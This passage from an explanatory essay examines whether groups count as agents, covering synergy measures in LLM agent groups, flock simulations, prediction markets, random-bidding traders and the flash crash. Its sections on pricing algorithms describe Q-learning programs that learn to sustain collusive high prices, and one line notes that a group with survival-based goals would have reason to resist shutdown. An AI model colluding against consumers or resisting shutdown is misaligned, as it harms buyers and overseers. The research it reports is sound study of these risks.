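Another set of tests checks, without using utility functions, whether the members jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. The standard example uses two fair coin tosses and their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match.

| First toss | Second toss | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
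| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the two tosses learns nothing about their exclusive-or, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who sees both tosses knows its value, and so gains one bit of information (the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). This bit is called synergy because neither toss provides any of it alone.

A method called partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

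total information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, and unique information from only one. In the coin example, the redundant information and the unique information from each source are all zero, and the synergy is one bit. If both sources recorded the same toss and the target was that toss, the whole bit would be redundant.

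Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They object that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" without a common definition, so nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. The proposed criterion would at least make such claims testable.

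Riedl and Rosas explain that information theory supplies only three equations for the four unknown parts, so the analyst must choose a separate definition for one of them, often redundancy. Several definitions are in use, and none is best for every purpose. The number of parts also grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more. Researchers who study larger groups therefore tend to measure pairs or triplets of members, and may miss synergy that exists only in larger subsets.

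### Ten language models guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

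The game is difficult because agents that all react in the same way will overshoot. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 50, for a total of 500. If they all drop to 20, the total falls to 200, and the group may keep swinging between too high and too low. To settle on the target, some agents need to change their guesses more than others.

Riedl's main experiment tested 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The first condition gave the agents only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do".

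Riedl tested whether the group's current error predicted its next error better than the agents' guesses did when the information from each guess was measured separately and added up. Riedl also tested for synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their next guesses, then compared the results with shuffled versions of the data and found signs of synergy in all three conditions.

The evidence is much stronger for the groups taken together than for any one group. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result at the usual 5% level, no more than expected by chance, while the combined result was highly significant. The measure can therefore support a claim about these groups in general, but it would not reliably identify which of them were integrated.

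When agents were instructed to think about others, the current guesses of three agents gave significant information about the group's next error, while in the other two conditions they gave almost none. Agents given this instruction also settled into more distinct roles. But the third agent's guess added little information beyond that from the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the shared feedback rather than forming more complex combinations.

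Riedl describes the groups in the third condition as integrated, goal-directed units, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both tended to do better. A way of coordinating emerged in these groups, but their goal came from the instructions, which gave every agent the task of helping the group reach the target.

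These results come from one game. Three of the four other models Riedl tried showed similar signs of synergy, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between high and low totals.

### A boundary around a flock

Both approaches so far depend on the analyst to say who belongs to the group. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, try to find the group's boundary in the data. They simulated 100 birds on a grid, each inferring its heading from those of its neighbours. The birds started facing random directions and gradually lined up.

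Maisto and colleagues then looked for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. If an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. In the simulation, some birds on the edge of the flock act like senses, passing influences inwards, and others act like muscles, passing them outwards. The other birds are either inside the flock or not part of it. The boundary shifts as birds join and leave. Because of this separation, Maisto and colleagues say that the flock has a form of agency, while each bird remains an agent too.

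To test whether the flock also had knowledge of its own, they added a predator that appeared briefly at a random place at step 5, when there was little or no flock, and again at step 35, when a large one had formed. Birds that sensed the predator fled in random directions and spread the alarm to their neighbours. Over 1,000 runs, the researchers measured how much information each of the 4,950 pairs of birds gave about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. On average, unique and redundant information stayed close to zero. Synergy rose clearly above chance only after the predator's second appearance. In the larger flock, it appeared in pairs up to five squares apart, whereas after the first appearance it was significant only for birds close together.

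The flock therefore carried information about the predator that an observer could recover only by looking at birds together. But the experiment does not show that the flock used this information. The birds fled because of the alarm rule, which was the same for both predators. Alignment broke down sooner after the second attack, and Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may have spread more efficiently. A simpler explanation is that the first predator arrived while the birds were still lining up, so alignment kept rising briefly before it fell.

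It is also hard to say what the flock's goal would be. It scatters when in danger because the modellers programmed the birds to confuse the predator that way. The birds keep the same internal model throughout, so the result about members with fixed policies would probably be a problem for describing the flock as one agent.

### Why synergy is not a goal

Synergy shows that a group is integrated in a particular way, but not what goals, if any, the group has. The exclusive-or of two coin flips has a full bit of synergy, even though coins have no goals. Riedl makes a similar point about the guessing game, noting that this sort of structure also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought.

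A group can also pursue a goal with little synergy. If ten identical pumps all switch on when a basement floods, one pump's behaviour reveals what the other nine are doing, so their information is redundant. But if three break, the rest keep removing the water. Riedl and Rosas associate redundancy with robustness and describe synergy as fragile, because the failure of a single member can destroy it. A group that keeps pursuing a goal after losing members may therefore need a good deal of redundancy, and a test that looked only for synergy could miss such a group.

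To find out whether a group has a goal, an analyst has to disturb the group and see whether it compensates. Economists do this when they force a pricing program to change its price and watch whether prices recover. Measures of synergy can help the analyst choose where to intervene, since they indicate which members' behaviour is linked.

### Who decides where the agent is

All these tests start from choices the analyst makes. Riedl and Rosas say that their theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the measure of redundancy. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under different ones. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise say that which translations between the two games are reasonable depends on the context.

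*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. One commitment is where to draw the system's boundary, since nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Another is which causal variables to use. The paper argues that in some cases a system counts as an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another that is equally plausible.

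A driverless fleet shows how this could happen. The fleet may reroute around a closed road and look like an agent if the description includes its dispatch software, but if the software counts as part of the environment, the same cars are only carrying out instructions. Both descriptions are true. The paper also calls the commitments arbitrary, which is harder to accept when an analyst has a definite purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the fleet will get around a roadblock has a good reason to include the software, and the tests can then give a definite answer.

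Enactivism, an approach to the study of mind that starts from living bodies, leads to a deeper objection. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, argue that a real agent draws its own boundary and does not need an observer to do it. Their basic example is a bacterium, whose internal chemistry produces the membrane that keeps that chemistry going. An observer can zoom out to the whole dish, but the dish does not maintain itself in this way. They adopt three conditions for agency:

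- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system changes its relationship with its environment, and these changes come more from within than from outside.
- Normativity: the system's goals arise from its own needs, such as the need to keep existing.

Stapleton and Froese apply these conditions to flocks that follow the rules of a well-known computer simulation, in which birds avoid collisions, match their neighbours' velocity and stay close together. Such a flock might satisfy the first two conditions, but they think it fails the third. The birds either follow the rules and form a flock, or they don't and there is no flock. The flock cannot detect a threat to its survival and change its behaviour in response. The birds in Maisto and colleagues' paper follow versions of the same three rules, so the two papers reach different conclusions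 about much the same flock. A larger simulation would not settle the disagreement, which is over whether an agent needs goals that serve its own survival.

Colonies of ants, bees and termites regulate their food supplies and temperature, guard their entrances, and recognise members by chemical markers. Individuals sacrifice themselves when intruders attack. Stapleton and Froese think these colonies may be the clearest cases of genuine collective agency, even though a colony can move only when each of its ants moves. They accept that human institutions might also qualify, since a country or a company can outlast its founders and has aims of its own.

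On this view, neither software agents nor groups of them qualify as agents, because people set the boundaries and goals of both. Stapleton and Froese do not rule out artificial agents in principle, but they held in 2015 that nobody had yet built a system that met the conditions.

The enactive standard would also exclude Pettit's robot, which stands bottles upright but has no needs of its own. This is a reason to prefer a behavioural test for predicting what a fleet or a firm will do next. The enactive conditions matter more for shutting a group down, because a group whose goals arise from its own survival would have a reason to resist.

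## Whether a market has beliefs and preferences of its own

Financial journalists write that "the market expects" or "wants" a cut in interest rates. A market might behave as if it had beliefs and preferences like these, even though its traders never vote on a joint view. Prices might move as though a single investor's beliefs determined them, and people's purchases might add up to those of one consumer with consistent preferences. Economists understand fairly well when prices behave this way, but purchases fit the single-consumer description much less often than prices fit the single-investor one.

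### How a price can act like a belief

The simplest case is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People often read a contract's price as a probability, so 60 cents means a 60% chance. But perhaps no trader thinks the chance is 60%.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what the price means if every trader follows the Kelly rule for deciding how much to stake. Staking everything on a favourable bet gives the highest expected profit, but a trader who keeps doing it will almost certainly go broke. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead, and over a long series of bets it makes a trader richer than an otherwise identical trader who bets differently. For a trader who believes the probability is p when the price is m,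 it says:

- if p is above m, stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of your wealth on the event
- if p is below m, stake a fraction (m − p)/m of your wealth against it.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that bets for and against an event balance only when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 each. Ana thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 and Ben thinks 0.4, so the price is 0.6. Ana stakes half her money, which buys about 83 contracts at 60 cents each. Ben stakes a third of his on the other side of those contracts, at 40 cents each. If the event happens, Ana ends up with $133.33 and Ben with $66.67. Ana now has two thirds of the wealth and Ben one third, so the price for the next similar event is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. If the event doesn't happen, Ana has $50, Ben has $150, and the next price is 0.5. The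 price changes in either case, even though Ana and Ben keep their original estimates.

An observer who initially gives Ana and Ben equal chances of being right would use Bayes' rule to raise the probability that Ana is right to 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two thirds, after the event happens. This is also Ana's new share of the wealth. Kelly betting always redistributes wealth according to Bayes' rule, so the market learns as a single Bayesian would, with the evidence stored in the distribution of wealth.

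Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly traders who started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs and bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price stayed very close to the proportion of past rounds in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two thirds.

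The market also predicts almost as well as its best trader, as measured by log loss. A forecaster's log loss is the sum of −ln(q) over all rounds, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The market's total loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. For Ana and Ben the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many rounds they play and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

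Averaging also avoids the discursive dilemma. If each "yes" from the trading firm's risk committee counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the averages are two thirds for volatility, two thirds for the counterparty and one third for both, which are consistent as probabilities.

### Where the comparison with one Bayesian fails

These results depend heavily on the Kelly rule. Cautious bettors often stake only a fraction of what it recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader behaves like a full Kelly trader whose belief lies somewhere between their own and the market price. The price is still a weighted average. But when the simulated traders staked a fifth of the recommended amount, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled, as if recent events counted for more than old ones.

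With other kinds of traders, the price may be a different sort of average, or it may have no general description. Some people buy contracts as insurance. A farmer might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if hail ruins the crop, even though he believes the chance is only 20%. The price then partly reflects how much the farmer fears the loss.

Money can also enter a market for reasons unrelated to evidence. If Ana wins her bet and a newcomer then arrives with $200 and a belief of 0.4, the price drops from 0.67 to 0.53, even if the newcomer is only guessing. A guesser's wealth gives a single Bayesian no reason to revise a belief.

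### Why consistent consumers can make an inconsistent market

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. A person with consistent preferences obeys the weak axiom of revealed preference: if they choose bundle of goods A when they could afford bundle B, they will not choose B when they could afford A.

Two households can each obey this axiom while their combined purchases break it. Suppose each spends $12 a week on rice and beans. Household A always buys six kilos of beans first and spends the rest on rice, while Household B buys six kilos of rice first and spends the rest on beans.

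| | Week 1: rice $1, beans $2 a kilo | Week 2: rice $2, beans $1 a kilo |
|---|---|---|
| Household A | 0 kg rice, 6 kg beans | 3 kg rice, 6 kg beans |
| Household B | 6 kg rice, 3 kg beans | 6 kg rice, 0 kg beans |
| Together | 6 kg rice, 9 kg beans | 9 kg rice, 6 kg beans |

In week 1 the two households spend a total of $24, although their week 2 purchases would have cost only $21 at week 1 prices. In week 2 they could have bought their week 1 purchases for $21, but again they don't. A single shopper who did this would seem to prefer each bundle to the other. Each household's own choices are consistent, but the two households together have no consistent preference between the bundles.

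The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which three economists established in the 1970s, shows how far this can go. It concerns an economy where consumers with ordinary, consistent preferences each start with some goods and trade them. A consumer's excess demand is what they want to hold at the going prices minus what they already have. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties of individual excess demand are sure to carry over to the total:

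- Continuity: demand does not jump when prices change slightly.
- Walras' law: the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.
- Homogeneity: only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that for any pattern of demand with these three properties, some set of ordinary consumers would produce it at all prices above a small minimum. The weak axiom is not one of the three, so a market made up entirely of rational consumers can lack consistent preferences.

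The theorem establishes what such consumers could do, and real ones may be better behaved. Making consumers more alike is not enough to remove the inconsistency. Kirman reports that he and Koch proved it remains even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Variety can help more, as in an example by Grandmont where consumers' preferences are so spread out that total demand behaves well even if individuals do nothing more rational than stay within their budgets. If preferences are spread out far enough, the economy's choices match those of a single consumer. The economy then has a preference only in an as-if sense, and Kirman denies that this consumer represents the people in it in any meaningful way.

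### When many consumers do act as one

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman set out a condition under which a group of consumers behaves exactly like one. At any given prices, an extra dollar has to change the demand for each good by the same amount, no matter who receives it. Each person's demand for a good then has the form

demand = a(p) + b(p) × income

where p stands for the prices. The a term can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. Total demand is the sum of the a terms plus b times total income, so it doesn't matter how people divide the income between them.

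The two households don't meet this condition. At week 1 prices, Household A would use an extra dollar to buy a kilo of rice, and Household B would buy half a kilo of beans. Real populations don't meet it either, since poor families tend to spend more of an extra dollar on food than rich ones do. Kirman says few economists would find such special assumptions plausible. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as people's own exists only under strong restrictions on people's utility functions.

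Many economic models treat all consumers as one "representative agent". Kirman argues that this simplification can mislead, because even if the representative's choices match consumers' combined choices today, they may stop matching after a policy change. He cites Kupiec and Sharpe's study of margin requirements, which limit how much traders can borrow to buy shares. In their model, a new requirement affects only some traders, so a representative agent that matched the market before the change no longer matches it afterward.

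The representative consumer can also disagree with everyone it represents. Kirman describes an example by Jerison in which two consumers' combined choices match those of a single consumer who prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, but both real consumers prefer *b*. A government that chose policies based on the representative's preferences could therefore make everyone worse off.

Kirman also objects that when a model with one consumer fails a test, economists can't tell whether their theory of how people behave is wrong or whether they were wrong to treat people as one consumer. US consumption, for example, varies less than one theory of saving predicts for a single consumer. Clarida's model reproduces the smoother pattern with people who each follow the theory and differ only in age.

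### Programs that bid at random

In 1993, Gode and Sunder tested whether an orderly market depends on its traders' efforts to do well for themselves. They replaced the traders with programs that made no such effort. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the idea came out of a course on program trading. The students first traded by hand in a market with six buyers and six sellers, then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of Sunder's, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code.

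Each buyer in the market had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell. The buyer programs bid a random amount between zero and their value, and the seller programs asked for a random amount between their cost and $200. The programs had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise anything. Gode and Sunder called them "zero-intelligence" traders.

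*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand: business students, programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss, and programs that could bid any amount from 1 to 200, even at a loss. The traders took part in a continuous double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asks at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Economists measure the market's efficiency as the actual gains from trade (the buyers' values minus the sellers' costs) divided by the largest gains possible. The students and the constrained programs both achieved efficiencies close to 99%. The unconstrained programs did worse, and their prices did not settle down.

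Avoiding losses is not enough to explain the high score. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which buyers would pay up to 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a unit, and sellers' units cost 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15, reached when the three highest buyer values are matched with the three lowest costs. If 10 is matched with 9, 8 with 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5.

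The auction's rules help to prevent this. Only the highest bid and the lowest offer count. Buyers with high values make higher random bids on average, and sellers with low costs make lower random offers, so these traders tend to trade first. After they leave, the remaining values and costs allow a narrower range of prices, and the last trades in a session tend to happen near the price at which supply equals demand.

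### What the random traders leave unexplained

Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a form of "market discipline", similar to a budget constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but it has no reason to stop them from paying more than the goods are worth to them, and it usually can't know what that value is. They argue that the ban makes the programs individually rational, because the programs accept only trades that leave them no worse off. Tubaro also concludes that the programs have more than zero intelligence. Sunder replies that the requirement is so weak that it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary budget or settlement rule. Gjerstad and Shachat seem right that the constraint comes from the programs rather than the market, but avoiding losses is still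 far less than trying to maximise profits.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. In their simulations, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people and 1.74 for programs with a simple form of learning. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can differ significantly from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who ends up with the goods than about prices.

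*Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result and finds that it depends crucially on a detail of the trading rules that others had overlooked. This limits how widely the result applies, but it also supports the idea that the rules account for much of the market's efficiency. Ladley reports that efficiency also falls when the traders operate in several linked markets.

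### What the market expects and what it wants

The random programs nearly maximise the total gains from trade, although none of them represents that total. Their collective behaviour fits the definition of an as-if goal, but the laboratory market is a special case and doesn't show that markets in general have preferences. Gjerstad and Shachat show that its buyers are equivalent to consumers who care about money plus a fixed value for each unit. Extra cash would not change how many units such a buyer wants, so Gorman's condition holds. In other markets, what people will pay depends on how rich they are, so the total would change if money were moved from one person to another.

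The market of random programs would not act to preserve the goal either. If the exchange gave priority to the lowest bid instead of the highest, the programs would keep bidding as before and the total gains would fall. The rules of trade and the ban on losses produce the orderly outcome without any trader having to aim at it.

The as-if belief also rests on special assumptions, but an analyst can check it against events. Each contract eventually pays out or doesn't, so the analyst can see whether events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time. A market's as-if preferences can't be checked this way, because no later event shows what they should have been.

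"The market expects a rate cut" can be a definite claim about prices, which may turn out to be wrong. "The market wants a rate cut" might mean that share prices would rise after a cut, but that is another expectation rather than a preference. Investors who own shares would gain from the rise, while those who had bet on a fall would lose. Their preferences usually can't be combined into one unless something like Gorman's condition holds. List and Pettit require an agent to have goals as well as beliefs, so a market with only an as-if belief does not qualify. Some groups within a market have a common interest, such as sellers who all gain from higher prices, and pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together.

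## Collusion and crashes among trading algorithms

### Three meanings of "trading floor"

"Trading floor" can refer to groups of very different sizes. It may mean one firm's desk, which has a manager and limits on what it can hold. It may also mean all the algorithms that trade one asset or price one product, even if they belong to rival firms, or the whole market, including investors, exchanges and people who trade related assets.

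A desk is the easiest of these to treat as an agent, because it belongs to a company with decision-making procedures. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement by Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund manager that Reuters had named as the large seller in the flash crash of May 2010. The firm said its portfolio managers had concluded that Europe's debt crisis was increasingly likely to spread to the United States, and had decided to cut their funds' exposure to shares quickly. They did this partly by selling futures. The statement describes a belief, a goal and an action based on both, although the goal may have belonged only to the managers.

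The case for treating the whole market as one agent is much weaker, because buyers gain from low prices and sellers from high ones. It is harder to decide whether the algorithms that trade one asset form a single agent. They have no manager or shared procedure, and although sellers share an interest in high prices, each can gain more by undercutting the others.

### How two programs learn to charge high prices

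Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this conflict in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both firms choose a price at the same time from a list of 15, and customers buy one of the products or neither. The paper's demand formula gives the following approximate profits per period.

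| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If the firms played only once, each would want to undercut a high price, and both would end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. When the game repeats indefinitely, two separate firms can also keep prices high if each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by such a threat, whether or not the firms discuss it.

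Each firm in the simulation used a Q-learning program, which chooses prices from a table of ratings. The table has a row for every pair of prices that the firms could have charged in the last period, which makes 225 rows, and a column for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next. A rating estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each choice the program updates one rating:

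new rating = (1 − α) × old rating + α × (profit + δ × best rating in the new row)

Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ controls how much weight it gives future profit. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose a price has a rating of 6.00, earns a profit of 0.32 and leads to a row whose best rating is 6.40. Its new rating is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40), or 6.06. The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to the ones with the highest ratings. They have no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate.

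Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the experiment. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. On a scale from 0% for the competitive profit to 100% for the monopoly profit, the programs typically reached 70% to 90%, averaging 85% in the main experiment. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was only 16% when δ was 0.35, which gave future profits much less weight. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little.

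### Forcing one program to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to respond to each other, which high prices alone do not show. They made one program undercut the other for a single period, then let both carry on with the strategies they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The initial cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, and a cut chosen to bring the largest immediate gain was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

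Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it. They found that after a small forced price cut, both programs dropped their prices even further before returning. They argued that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the programs were just settling back to their usual prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same game and then switched off learning. They found the same pattern after a forced price cut, but also after a forced price rise. When one program moved up to the monopoly price, the other cut its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the pairs, and prices then returned to their earlier levels. Epivent and Lambin had already reported price wars after price rises in this game. Deterring undercutting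 does not require a program to cut its price when its rival raises one, although in theory a firm could punish any departure from the usual prices.

The return to high prices may also have a simpler cause. Once learning is off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the prices from all 225 starting points and found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. Such a pair will always go back to its usual prices after any disturbance. Even programs with random ratings returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. This does not rule out punishment, since programs that punished and always forgave would also return from every starting point, but it makes the return weak evidence of punishment.

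Two further tests make the case for punishment look weaker:

- Each trained program played against one that charged a high price until the other undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. About 77% of the trained programs undercut it within four periods. They had never met this opponent and could no longer learn, so the result shows only that they carried no general rule for dealing with threats.
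- Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible strategy against each program's actual partner. It would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. A single undercut usually did not pay, but a longer plan that anticipated the partner's reactions did.

The second result seems at first to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that both programs played a best response in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only one-step improvements from the prices the programs usually charged. Training also matters. Most of their pairs trained for a fixed two million steps. In the five that followed the original stopping rule, the possible gain was 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to show how large the gain usually is.

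Q-learning programs can still learn a real punishment rule. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experimental study, used a program that had learned to charge the competitive price for one period after a competitor deviated and then cooperate again. Competitors did better by colluding with it than by undercutting it. Researchers therefore have to check whether punishment explains high prices for each set of programs.

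### High prices without threats

Collusion can work differently among traders, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by simulating speculators with private information about an asset's value. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes its setting as a repeated and generalised version of Kyle's 1985 trading game. In Kyle's game, the price responds to the total of everyone's orders, including those from people who trade for unrelated reasons. If a speculator who knows that an asset is cheap buys a lot of it, the price rises and reveals the information. Speculators as a group therefore earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each is tempted to trade a little more than the others.

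Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and found that the programs sustained profits above the competitive level. They identified two mechanisms behind these profits, which arise under different conditions.

In a price-trigger strategy, the programs trade cautiously as long as the price stays within a normal range. An unusual price suggests that someone has traded too much, and the programs respond by trading heavily for a time, which cuts everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues find this strategy when there is little random trading and many investors do not respond to information. With less random trading, the price is a better sign of what the other programs did.

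Under other conditions the cause is an "over-pruning bias" in learning. Suppose a program tries a large purchase and loses money because other investors happen to sell at the same time. It lowers its rating for large purchases and may never try one again, in which case the rating stays too low. A lucky result does less lasting harm because the program repeats the choice and corrects the rating. Large trades are more exposed to this kind of bad luck, so programs that learn in the same way can all end up trading cautiously without threatening or even detecting one another.

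Other work finds high prices without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes programs that store too little information about the past to encode a threat but still reach high prices if they don't explore enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last forever without punishment, and points out that tests for punishment would miss them.

The word "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that colluding means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say their programs have no "agreement, communication, or intent". This is a fair objection to the word, and the distinction matters in competition law, which mostly targets agreements. But the objection doesn't settle whether the programs as a group have a goal.

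### Whether high prices are the group's goal

The main evidence for a group goal is that the pair of pricing programs returns to high prices after a forced cut, as a group pursuing high profits should. The high prices also depend more on the pairing than on either program. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning switched off, an index of how far prices exceeded the competitive level fell from 0.669 to 0.134. They describe collusion as a convention that belongs to the pair, since neither program could carry it over to a new partner.

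If the programs keep learning, they can also recover from losing a partner. Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new partners and found that the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again. The new pairs settled down in less than a tenth of the original training time, although at somewhat lower profits. This looks more like pursuing a goal than returning to old prices does, because the programs had to find a new way to keep prices high.

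But the pair does not act as a single owner would. If both programs are charging 1.78 and one moves up to the monopoly price, the demand formula implies that their combined profit rises slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.66. A pair that aimed at joint profit would have no reason to respond with a price war. Calvano and colleagues also gave one firm lower costs than the other. A single owner would have shifted sales to the lower-cost firm, but the programs split the gains from collusion in favour of the higher-cost one. As the difference in costs grew, the joint profit gain fell from 85% to 71%.

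Each program's learning from its own profits explains these results better than a shared goal does. Each program raised its rating for actions that had earned it high profits with that partner, and the two sets of ratings adapted to each other. The rematched programs recovered by the same process. An analyst who knows the learning rule and the game can simulate all this without assuming that the pair has a goal. The analyst will also correctly predict the price war after a price rise, which someone who assumed the pair was maximizing joint profit would get wrong.

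When learning is switched off, the programs' policies are fixed, so under Jørgensen and colleagues' result the pair would not normally count as a non-trivial agent.

The over-pruning mechanism gives even less reason to attribute a goal to the group. The speculators' profits stay high because each program has stopped trying large trades. If an engineer made one of them trade heavily, nothing in this mechanism would lead the others to push it back to smaller trades. Price-trigger strategies offer a better case for a group goal, because the programs respond to signs of heavy trading in a way that makes it costly. Even then, each program may be doing only what is best for itself given how the others respond.

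### How far the results carry over to real markets

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing. It also reports that collusion disappears when Q-learning programs explore enough.

Learning is also slow. At one typical setting in Calvano and colleagues' study, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that in financial markets millions of interactions can take place within days or even hours. But they add that the supply and demand in their model would have to be changed to fit those markets.

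A firm could instead train its program in a simulation before using it, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* says firms often do. But the program would meet competitors it did not train with, and the rematching tests suggest that it would at first lose most of its ability to keep prices high.

Real markets are also more complicated than the simulated one. When Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and undercutting was often profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the programs 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, and their index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, leaving prices above the competitive level but much closer to it.

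*Learning to Charge More* cites a study of actual petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing software raised stations' margins only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the higher margins came from how competing stations responded to one another, because software that was simply better at judging what drivers would pay should have helped stations without competitors too. The finding does not show that stations punished price cuts. The software also relied on deep neural networks, according to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), whereas the simulations used simple Q-learning.

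### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading algorithms can also interact in ways that benefit almost none of their owners. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and also analyzes more than 15,000 trading accounts.

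The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Each minute, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

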